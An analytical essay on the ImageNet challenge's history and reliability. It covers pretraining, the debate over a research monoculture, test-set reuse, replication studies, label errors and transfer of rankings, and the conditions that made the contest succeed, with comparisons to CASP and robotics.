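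The organisers had a cleaner comparison for the challenge's detection task, finding every object in a picture. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a system for finding objects without raising false alarms. Between 2013 and 2014 the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9, while the organisers also enlarged the training set. A team from the University of Amsterdam ran its systems in enough combinations to show what each change was worth:

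| Method | Training pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Detection set of 2013 | 22.6 |
| 2013 | Detection set of 2014 | 26.3 |
| 2014 | Detection set of 2014 | 32.0 |
| 2014 | Detection set of 2014 and the main task's pictures | 35.4 |

Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that the winning score rose because of "impressive algorithmic innovation" and not just more data. This seems right for the winning score, which rose by 21.3 points, since each addition of data gained only about one to four points for the teams that tried it. But for the Amsterdam team, more data accounted for 7.1 of the 12.8 points gained and the new method for 5.7. In both cases, the gains attributed to method include the effect of any increase in network size, which the organisers did not separate out.

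*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the computation used for leading AI results. That computation doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, which is more than a tenfold increase per year. Growth sped up because AlexNet had given researchers and companies a reason to buy many more processors, not because processors had suddenly begun to improve that fast.

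### Training once and using the network again

ImageNet also affected research on problems unrelated to its thousand categories. Researchers found that they could train a network on the challenge's pictures (pretraining), then replace its last layer with one for a different task and continue training on a much smaller dataset (fine-tuning). This works because the early layers learn to detect things like edges and textures, which are as useful for finding a bicycle as for telling dog breeds apart.

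Object detection was the first big success. R-CNN, a system by Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley, cut out regions of a picture that might contain an object and ran a pretrained network on each. It scored 31.4 on the 2013 detection test, against 22.6 for that year's official winner. Most later detectors and many other vision programs adopted ImageNet pretraining, according to *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021). Pretraining let laboratories with only a few thousand labelled pictures use deep networks, which may have done as much to spread deep learning as the contest itself.

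Later experiments showed that researchers had overestimated how much of ImageNet they needed. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros pretrained networks on reduced versions of the dataset. Halving the number of pictures per category or merging the thousand categories into 127 broad ones only slightly worsened results on other tasks. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, were apparently not what made the features useful.

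Kaiming He and colleagues went further in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) and trained standard detectors on COCO without ImageNet, starting from random weights. With longer training, these detectors could often match the accuracy of pretrained ones. They also pointed out that detectors had been trained from scratch before pretraining became customary, and that the difficulty of doing so had since become conventional wisdom. Even pretraining on a set of Instagram pictures 3,000 times the size of ImageNet had improved detection on COCO by only about 1.5 points.

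The survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) notes that detectors trained from random weights still performed well with only a tenth of the COCO pictures. It concludes that pretraining may speed up learning but does not necessarily make the final detector more accurate. It also notes that ImageNet is poor preparation for some kinds of images, such as depth images and three-dimensional medical scans, because its pictures are ordinary colour photographs.

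Pretraining may still have been necessary in 2013. By 2018 researchers had larger detection datasets, more computing power and designs like ResNet's that made deep networks far easier to train from random weights, none of which the Berkeley team had. Even if pretraining only saved time, that would support the claim that ImageNet sped up research, because one laboratory could do the long first stage of training and hundreds of others could skip it.

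### What happened to the other methods

Neural networks were one approach among several in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson counted the papers on five families of methods among about 90,000 published by 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013. The numbers for the other families stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew quickly. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field with one dominant approach and one measure of success.

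They give several explanations. Rival methods could not make as much use of graphics processors and large datasets. When a paper's value depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to start from the best existing system and alter it slightly. Large companies also had the data and machines that big networks needed, and had less reason to look for alternatives. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because it reliably gave some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough might never come. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, another version of the paper, adds that reviewers have little to go on except a deep network's score, because nobody can easily inspect how it reaches its answers. This strengthens the benchmarks that favoured deep learning to begin with.

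Dotan and Milli also question the fairness of the comparison, because which method does better depends on the amount of data. Some methods do well with few examples and then level off, while deep networks start badly and overtake them as the data grow. They argue that the 2012 result drew the field towards tests with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Koch and Peterson's history offers some support for this. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables showing only final accuracy largely replaced these plots.

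The objection is strong for anyone who has only a few hundred medical scans and no suitable pretrained network. It is weaker as a criticism of the 2012 contest, where a test with a great many examples was reasonable because people can collect that many photographs of ordinary objects.

Researchers who kept to their old subjects tended to be cited less. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013. They scored the similarity of each person's new papers to their earlier ones from 0 to 100. After 2013, ten extra points of similarity were associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year, but also with more papers. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams were slower to change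 subjects.

Two percentile points is not much, and it doesn't suggest a field that crushed dissent, although the figures cover only the papers these two conferences accepted, not the ones they rejected. The flat publication counts could also mean that researchers moved away from methods that tested poorly, rather than that the field became a monoculture. A field gets little out of its tests if it never moves resources away from losing methods. Speech researchers largely gave up hand-written rules after the contests of the late 1980s, and few people now think they should have kept half their effort on rules for the sake of variety.

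Koch and Peterson accept much of this. They describe the years after 2012 as a time of explosive progress and say that no one can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse than basic science. But they also list serious drawbacks, which are electricity use, dependence on a few companies, and systems that nobody can explain. Two prominent researchers, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, compared deep learning to alchemy in a 2017 speech because so much of it worked without a theory. LeCun replied that rejecting methods for that reason was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

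The results so far favour LeCun's side of this argument. The same broad approach spread from photographs to speech, text and the prediction of protein structures, and it has kept improving since 2021, when Koch and Peterson's history ends. But we can't tell from these results what the neglected methods would have achieved with similar funding and as many researchers. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another contributor to the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, complains of a "herd mentality" even within deep learning, with too many people working on essentially the same thing.

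Researchers' choice of datasets is concentrated too. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets researchers used for which tasks. Koch's 2023 summary of the work gives the sample as 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020. The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. If ten datasets each appear in ten papers, the coefficient is 0. If one appears in 91 papers and the other nine in one each, it is 0.81.

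Over those years, researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. They also borrowed many datasets made for other tasks, and a few elite institutions had produced most of the popular datasets. A shared test requires some of this concentration, because scores on different pictures can't be compared, as Highleyman discovered with punch cards in the 1960s. The risk is that a whole community adapts its methods to the quirks of one dataset. The sample begins three years after AlexNet, so we can't tell from it whether ImageNet started the trend.

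## Did better ImageNet scores mean better image recognition?

The winning error of 2.25% in 2017 was measured on a set of photographs that had not changed since 2012. Teams could score themselves on the hidden test pictures only twice a week, but the 50,000 validation pictures had public labels, so teams could score themselves on those as often as they liked, and most papers reported those results. Over the years researchers tested a very large number of networks on the same pictures. They kept the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes may have worked only on those pictures.

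### Why reusing a test should mislead

Take a network that somebody chose without looking at the test pictures. Let R̂ be its error on n test pictures and R the error it would make on new pictures of the same kind. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two can be more than ε apart:

P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If k networks take the test, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to d, the accepted chance of failure, and solving for ε gives

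ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n)).

For a million networks, 50,000 pictures and a 5% chance of failure,

ε = √(ln(40,000,000) / 100,000) = √(17.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.013.

With 95% confidence, all million scores are within about 1.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin for a single network is 0.6 points, so testing a million networks instead of one only roughly doubles it.

But the formula assumes that all k networks were fixed in advance. Researchers look at one score before they design the next network, so the later networks depend on the test pictures. Suppose a test has 10,000 pictures, each of a cat or a dog, and somebody submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. Nearly all of them score within a percentage point or two of 50%. The same person then reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer for each picture. The combined sheet gets about 60%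 right, even though all the guesses were made without looking at the pictures.

For 1,001 sheets fixed in advance, the formula gives a margin of 2.3 points, but the score for this sheet is off by ten. The 2.3-point margin does not apply because the earlier scores determined which sheets to reverse, and they could have led to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Using that number as k gives a margin of about 19 points. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that adapting to earlier scores does not always spoil a test, but it can widen the error bounds substantially, so a reliable result may need many more test examples.

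### A second test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by making a new test set that nobody could have tuned a network to. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from Flickr that dated from around the time ImageNet's makers collected theirs, because things like cars and mobile phones have changed since. Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 candidate pictures at a time, with instructions based on the original ones, and at least ten workers judged each picture.

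The team also mixed pictures from the original validation set into every batch. On average, 71% of the workers who saw one of these pictures agreed that it showed the named object. For each category, the team then drew ten new pictures with a similar spread of agreement, averaging 73%, and removed wrong ones by hand. The new set had 10,000 pictures.

Every network did worse on them. The scores here are top-1 accuracies, which count only the first guess:

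| Method | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop in points | Place before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1st, 3rd |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4th, 1st |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21st, 21st |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43rd, 44th |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64th, 64th |
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65th, 65th |

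The team reports accuracy drops of 11 to 14 points, though a few of the best networks lost slightly less. When each network was allowed five guesses per image, the best one's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the contest winners five years earlier. But the networks' ranking hardly changed.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, since with 10,000 pictures it rarely moves a score by more than a point. Overfitting, meaning that researchers had adapted their networks to the particular pictures in the test, was the obvious suspect. But then the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came out of the longest series of trials on the same pictures. Instead they lost slightly less. The new accuracies follow a straight line,

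new = 1.11 × original − 20.2,

so if one network led another by ten points on the old pictures, it typically led by about eleven on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Networks for CIFAR-10 take little compute to train, so researchers have probably tuned them even more heavily than ImageNet networks. Yet a ten-point lead on the original test set grew to about 17 points on the new one.

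They concluded that the new pictures were simply a bit harder. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, they drew two more sets from the same candidates, taking pictures on which more of the workers agreed:

| How the team chose the pictures | Average agreement among workers | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement for each picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
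| The ten with most agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels in all three sets were correct as far as the team could tell. Yet the average score varied by 14 points depending on the set, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks after AlexNet. An accuracy of 83% therefore depends heavily on how the pictures were selected.

They also sketch a simple model in which harder pictures lower every score without changing the order. Each picture has a difficulty t, each network has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy on the whole set is

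Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ is 1, two networks with skills 1.3 and 0.9 score 82% and 74% when μ is 0. When μ rises to 0.5, they score 71% and 61%, close to what happened to PNASNet and VGG-19. Recht and colleagues offer this only to illustrate how such a pattern could arise, and real pictures surely differ in more than one kind of difficulty.

The replication would have missed overfitting if tuning to the test had inflated all scores by about the same amount, because the new networks would have kept their lead and the line would look the same. A later analysis by Logan Engstrom and others makes this less likely to be the main cause of the drop. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the analysis traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had introduced by accident. With only about ten votes per picture, some pictures that most people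 would find doubtful get a high tally by luck, so a set matched on tallies can be harder than the original.

Recht and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why years of reuse did so little damage. The first is that researchers mostly ignore a result unless it clearly beats the previous best, so most scores never influence later work. The cheat with the coin, by contrast, needed all 1,000 scores. The second is that networks trained in similar ways on the same pictures may be so alike that few candidates are truly different. Their experiments don't favour either explanation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it is still less than clear why such heavily used benchmarks should give reliable rankings.

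### Different pictures

Recht's pictures were meant to be as similar to the originals as possible, but other researchers have tried less similar ones. ObjectNet is a test set of objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Standard ImageNet networks have a top-1 accuracy 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would have looked like if people had chosen its pictures without seeing them. They searched LAION, a collection of 400 million web pictures with captions, and accepted a picture if its caption contained the category's name and was close in meaning to the dictionary definition. The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of the contest's categories. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet.

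CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, did about equally well on both collections, so these pictures were not harder in any obvious way. But LAIONet's pictures varied more within most categories. Shirali and Hardt think this is because the Mechanical Turk workers saw each picture before accepting it and tended to accept typical ones, whereas a caption contains much less information about how typical a picture looks. They also found that, of Recht's three sets, those with less agreement among workers were more like LAIONet. This fits Recht's finding that networks do best on pictures that nearly everybody accepts.

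### Do the rankings carry over?

The drops matter less if the aim is to tell which of two networks is better. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, on 12 other image collections, including foods, birds, cars, textures and Caltech-101. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other collections was 0.96 when the ImageNet-trained networks were fine-tuned, and 0.99 when they were frozen and only a simple classifier was trained on top.

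Those figures reflect both a network's design and what it has learned from ImageNet's pictures. To isolate the effect of design, Kornblith and colleagues also trained the same designs from random weights on each collection. The correlation fell to 0.55. It was 0.86 on collections with at least 10,000 training pictures, but only 0.29 on the smaller ones, which was not statistically significant. So designs that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other collections, but the small collections gave little evidence of this.

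Even the 0.99 correlation depended on training all 16 networks with the same settings. With the published versions, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not significant. Some common training tricks, such as dropout, raised ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. The drop was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

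*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed the data most. Like ImageNet, its collection has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but it excludes ImageNet's categories and used no human labellers. A program chose the pictures by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, so many labels are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, including AlexNet and more recent ones. They followed fixed tuning rules so that they could not keep adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected.

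All nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracies were far lower, from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But in both cases the best network was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. Salaudeen and Hardt infer that for comparing designs there may be nothing special about ImageNet except its size and variety, and that a benchmark may not even need clean labels. (For pretraining, ImageNet's cleaner pictures still worked better.)

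This is good evidence that researchers using another large collection would have recognised the same inventions as improvements. It is weaker evidence that they would have made those inventions, since all nine designs already existed. The nine are also milestones, and most are well separated in accuracy. But when Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the results of most of the best networks overlapped across runs.

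Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, reached a less comfortable result. They fine-tuned 19 networks on six collections that people had assembled for a practical purpose. From the networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, they estimated how much a better ImageNet score was worth, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Gain for ten extra points on ImageNet |
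|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope pictures | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in pictures from automatic cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite pictures | 0.0 |

Individual networks scatter widely around these trends, so the figures are rough. On the satellite pictures, most networks were already above 99%, so they had almost no room to improve. Results on the eye pictures could still improve, since changing the colours and shapes of the training pictures more aggressively raised them by about three points on the same scale. Yet newer designs brought no significant improvement there after VGG, a network from 2014.

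Kornblith worked on both studies, but their results differ for networks of similar accuracy. Fang and colleagues ruled out size as the explanation, since their collections were about as large as the earlier 12. The number of categories doesn't seem to matter either, because they repeated the test on CIFAR-10, which has only ten, and again found a strong correlation. They point out that all 12 earlier collections, like ImageNet, consisted of pictures scraped from the web, often with search engines. Medical equipment and automatic cameras produce different kinds of pictures.

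This is probably only part of the answer. Cassava leaves look more like ImageNet's pictures than stained proteins do, yet networks with better ImageNet scores did better on the proteins and hardly any better on the leaves. The trends also depend on how widely the networks' ImageNet scores range. When Fang and colleagues included AlexNet and other weak networks, the trends looked strong on these tasks as well. So the large improvements of the early years seem to have helped with many kinds of images, while later ones helped mainly with other photographs from the web.

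### Wrong labels and missing labels

Everything so far takes ImageNet's labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 validation pictures on which a network's confident answers conflicted with the label. Five workers then looked at each of them. They confirmed 2,916 label problems, almost 6% of the whole set:

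| What most workers saw | Pictures |
|---|---|
| The program's label and not ImageNet's | 1,428 |
| Both objects | 597 |
| Neither object | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

The true number is presumably higher, because nobody checked the pictures the program had not flagged. Earlier reviewers of the full collection had disagreed with only 0.3% of the labels they checked.

Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change the ranking of networks. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The mistakes are systematic, so a large network can learn them from the training pictures and repeat them on the test pictures. If the share of mislabelled pictures rose by six percentage points, the small ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

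Pictures with several correct labels are more common than pictures with wrong labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that Vaishaal Shankar and others relabelled 20,000 of the validation pictures and found that roughly a fifth had more than one valid label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found almost the same share in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). They had workers name every object in 10,000 pictures, and 2,156 showed objects from at least two categories. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one in ImageNet's label.

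Top-1 accuracy was about ten points lower on pictures with several objects. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the picture, so the networks had mostly been naming something that was there. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly half of the errors that remained in later networks were valid alternative labels, but that people could easily recognise about 40% as real mistakes, even for the most advanced networks.

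The trouble arose partly because the original workers did not know what the other categories were. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original yes-or-no procedure with other labels, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of the pictures. In such cases the label depended on which search query had found the picture. Some categories, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", overlap so much that no network the team tested could tell them apart much better than chance.

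### Learning how the labels were made

Networks can also learn patterns from the labelling process that have nothing to do with recognising objects. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Pictures in this category often show a soldier, and people tend to name the military uniform as the main object. Networks still label these pictures "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned that a picture with both the helmet and a uniform usually came from a search for the helmet.

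Beyer and colleagues measured how much this contributes to scores. They collected candidate labels from a varied group of networks, then had five people judge each disputed picture, with up to eight candidates shown at once. The new labels, called ReaL, allow several correct answers per picture. Of the pictures in the category "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A program that recognised everything and named one of the valid objects at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two recent networks matched it 71% of the time.

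Recent progress also looked smaller when measured with the new labels. An extra point of ImageNet accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The two best networks agreed with the new labels slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did (90.5% against 90.0%), so past that level, a better match with ImageNet's labels is doubtful evidence of better recognition.

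This is compatible with Recht and colleagues' finding that newer networks gained more on fresh pictures, because they had copied ImageNet's labelling procedure along with the rest of its method. A network that had learned the quirks of that procedure would score better on both the old pictures and the new ones, and only a different way of labelling could reveal this. So researchers may have avoided overfitting to the 50,000 pictures while overfitting, to some degree, to the way ImageNet's makers had labelled them. Some of the flattening could also be because networks that already score near 90% have less room to improve.

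### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka use these studies to work out which conclusions an ImageNet score can support. They borrow their method from psychology, where researchers can infer little about intelligence from an intelligence test score without further assumptions about the test. In their scheme, a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A (M ∧ A → I), and each assumption needs its own evidence.

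They say that inferring from a low ImageNet error that a network is good at recognising images takes three steps. The result has to carry over to new pictures of the same kind, then to other image benchmarks, and then to image recognition in general. They consider the first step well supported, with some worry about reuse of the test set. They think the second fails for absolute scores, because accuracy drops sharply when the pictures change even slightly. They find the third plausible within limits, such as the single label per picture and the lenient rule that allows five guesses.

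Rankings are much more reliable at the second step, because networks that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore think that ImageNet was good enough for tracking engineering progress in computer vision, even though its scores do not give error rates for image recognition in general. On this view, ImageNet scores can support the claim that ResNet recognises images better than AlexNet, but not the claim that a network recognises images as well as people do, because the score can change by 14 points depending on which pictures are used.

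The conclusion seems right, but they slightly overstate the evidence on rankings. They write that Kornblith and colleagues found that rankings held almost perfectly, which is true of networks pretrained on ImageNet but much less true of designs trained from scratch. The results on medical and satellite images also suggest limiting the claim to photographs like those found on the web.

Small differences in ImageNet scores are also weak evidence of better recognition. A network called SimCLR beats ResNet-50 by about half a point on ImageNet's labels, 76.6% to 76.1%, but loses by a tenth of a point on Beyer's labels. The winning leads in later contests were often not much bigger. The 2017 winner improved on the previous year's error by 0.74 points, whereas AlexNet had beaten the runner-up by about 11.

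## Which conditions made the ImageNet competition work?

Researchers have published thousands of datasets and often advertise new ones as "the ImageNet of" their subject, but few become widely used. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM, Koch, Denton and colleagues found that only eight datasets each appeared more than 500 times in five years of machine learning papers, while most appeared in fewer than ten.

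It is hard to say what ImageNet had that the others lacked, because nearly everyone who explains its success already knew how it had turned out. Moritz Hardt, who worked on ImageNot, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the success of benchmarks is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, complains that people would rather develop more statistical tests than find out why open data, reusable code and competition work so well. Any list of conditions is therefore partly guesswork, but experiments have tested a few, and some others can be compared with conditions in other fields.

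### Choosing the problem

Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, credit the competition's success to the choice of problem. They call a problem a "north star" if it is important enough to draw a whole field's effort, and they give two reasons for choosing object recognition. Digital cameras and the internet had created a demand for programs that could catalogue and search photographs. Brain research also suggested that recognising objects is basic to human vision, since people can tell a tiger from a lamb within 300 milliseconds and have brain regions that respond to specific objects.

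This explains Li's choice of problem better than it explains the contest's success. Li and Krishna's other north stars include Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human, and the AI founders' hope, a few years later, of building machines that use language and form abstractions. Those goals inspired people for decades without producing anything like the contest's fall in error between 2012 and 2017. Object recognition differed because Li's group turned it into a much narrower task in which a program chose among 1,000 names for a photograph and could be plainly right or wrong.

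The competition did not attract many teams at first, and fewer entered after the first year. It probably mattered more that sceptics such as Malik had accepted the test before a neural network won it. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that benchmarking seems to work best when a community accepts a single benchmark as relevant and sets aside its deeper theoretical disputes. In 2012 enough vision researchers agreed on how to count errors, even though they still disagreed about neural networks.

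### What an automatic score changes

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has an older explanation from the DARPA speech contests. *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) lists the ImageNet challenge among the later examples of the same approach and gives three reasons it worked. Sponsors could see progress, researchers could test every small change themselves, and teams that shared data and a measure began to learn from one another, partly because DARPA required them to explain their methods when they received their results. In time, many groups joined without any funding.

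Liberman says that in such contests the error usually falls by a fixed percentage each year until it levels off. If e₀ is the first error, a the level at which progress stops and r the yearly reduction, the error after t years is

eₜ = a + (e₀ − a)(1 − r)ᵗ.

ImageNet's winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25% in seven years, or about 30% a year if we assume it could eventually reach zero. But the yearly reductions ranged from 9% to 46%, and several of the largest came with new network designs, whereas Liberman says progress usually comes from many small improvements. Constant testing therefore explains the steady progress better than it explains AlexNet.

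A contest also needs room for improvement. With 100,000 test pictures and an error of 28.2%, chance typically moves a score by about 0.14 percentage points, so entrants could make many successive improvements that were clearly not luck. Even the first winner did far better than random guessing, so the task was not hopeless. Some people who shared John Pierce's doubts about speech recognition had objected that measuring progress is useless if the goal is impossible. The hardware and methods of 2012 proved good enough for ImageNet, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2009.

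### Shared data, shared code and a contest

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices. Researchers share their data, they share code that others can run again, and they compete on defined tasks with public scores. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks a field needs all three, in a form so convenient that anyone can rerun another team's experiment within minutes, and describes what happens when one is missing:

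| Missing practice | What researchers cannot do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Agree on what counts as an improvement | Exploratory analysis of published data |
| Shared code | Build directly on the winner's work | The $1 million Netflix contest, decided in 2009 |
| Shared data | Compare methods on the same cases | Clinical research on private patient records |

Liberman gives a similar example of data without a contest. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which began in 2004, shares its data but had no fixed versions of its datasets, no scoring rule and no workshops devoted to a common task. Neither Donoho nor Liberman measures how much these gaps slowed research, so the examples illustrate the argument more than they test it.

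ImageNet's history is consistent with the idea that sharing code helped. The contest had shared pictures, a score and a workshop from the start, but most entrants switched to deep networks only after Krizhevsky had published AlexNet's code. They had also just seen AlexNet win, so the code alone doesn't explain the switch.

Free access mattered for similar reasons. Li and Krishna write that the team wanted to open up research on object recognition, so it gave the dataset to any interested researcher. A rival collection, LotusHill, had very detailed labels for 636,748 pictures and video frames, but Russakovsky and colleagues note that it was not free. Even free data would have been of limited use to a university team if training had required a supercomputer instead of the two graphics cards Krizhevsky used.

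Donoho argues that deep learning itself was replaceable, and that if AlexNet had not appeared in 2012, another method could have won, attracted the same billions of dollars and improved in much the same way. Donoho points out that earlier contests had used other methods to bring the recognition of faces, fingerprints and voices to human level, and cites later work in which a more efficient and more easily explained design matched AlexNet's jump in accuracy.

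The claim is hard to accept in full. Matching AlexNet in hindsight is easier than inventing a rival in 2012, and a later match doesn't show that the rival would have reached an error of 2.25%. Progress in contests also stalls. Liberman recalls that the error on conversational telephone speech had stopped falling at 20% to 30% around 2000, despite shared data and regular tests. Deep networks greatly improved results on this kind of speech about ten years later.

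### How good do the labels have to be?

ImageNet could be large because almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a cat. Li and Krishna contrast this with medical scans. Mechanical Turk workers cannot find tumours in them, specialists are scarce and expensive, and regulations restrict who may see the scans.

The labels had to be cheap to collect, but to rank systems, they may not have needed to be as accurate as the organisers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues considered TinyImages, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, less suitable for testing because its labels were unchecked and contained many errors. But ImageNot's labels were also unchecked, and the network designs ranked in the same order on it as on ImageNet. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has since proved that when labellers are unreliable, collecting one label for each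 item is the best way to rank systems.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose every picture shows either a cat or a dog, and each labeller is right with probability q. On a picture where system A is right and system B is wrong, A gets the point with probability q and B gets it with probability 1 − q. Averaged over many pictures,

measured lead = (2q − 1) × true lead.

As long as q is above one half, wrong labels shrink the better system's lead but don't reverse it. If A truly leads by two points, the systems disagree on 10% of the pictures, and labellers are right 80% of the time, an organiser who can afford 30,000 labels has these options:

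| Use of the labels | Labels that are right | Measured lead | Typical effect of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 pictures, one label each | 80% | 1.2 points | 0.18 points |
| 10,000 pictures, majority of three | 90% | 1.6 points | 0.32 points |

The measured lead is larger with three labels, but it is easier to distinguish from chance with one. This assumes that label errors are unrelated to the systems, which isn't quite true of ImageNet's systematic errors.

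### Why the rankings were reliable

Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly produce rankings, because the order of the systems carries over to other datasets far better than their accuracy does. One likely reason the order carries over is that ImageNet's entrants trained on the same pictures. When systems learn from whatever their makers found on the internet, as language models do, Hardt warns that a worse system may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. Extra training data could not explain AlexNet's win in 2012, because it won even when trained only on the supplied pictures.

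Hiding the test answers seems to have mattered less than textbooks suggest. Statisticians advise keeping a test set hidden. Machine learning researchers instead put test sets such as ImageNet's validation pictures online, where people used them repeatedly, and Hardt observes that the rankings held up anyway. Hiding the answers is still useful when a prize or a company's reputation is at stake, because entrants then have a reason to cheat, as the Baidu case showed. But there is little evidence that the field's progress depended on it.

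### Protein structure prediction

CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, began in 1994. Its organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the answers are hidden from entrants. The contest had a shared task, a numerical score and secret answers long before ImageNet existed, but the great jump in accuracy came only with DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, in 2018 and especially 2020.

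Donoho attributes the jump to new ideas and energy from machine learning, and says that CASP also benefited as researchers shared more data and code. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize for this work as the first for research driven by benchmarks. The prize shows how much such a contest can eventually contribute, but the breakthrough took a quarter of a century, so a good test evidently isn't enough by itself. AlexNet came only two years after the ImageNet competition began, largely through good timing, because cheap graphics processors and workable deep networks already existed.

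CASP also shows that a field doesn't need untrained labellers if somebody else has already paid for the answers. Determining a protein's shape takes experts and costly equipment, but biologists had been doing it for decades for their own purposes and putting the results in a public archive. Li's group had no comparable archive of labelled photographs and had to find a cheap way to make one.

### Why robots are harder to compare

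Corke, Dayoub and colleagues (2020), in *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?*, ask why robotics had advanced more slowly than vision. They think deep learning is only part of the answer, and also credit vision's progress to standard measures, competitions, immediate publication online and the money that companies could make from the results. A vision paper typically reports the percentage by which one method beats another, whereas a robotics paper often shows a robot succeeding without reporting how often it failed.

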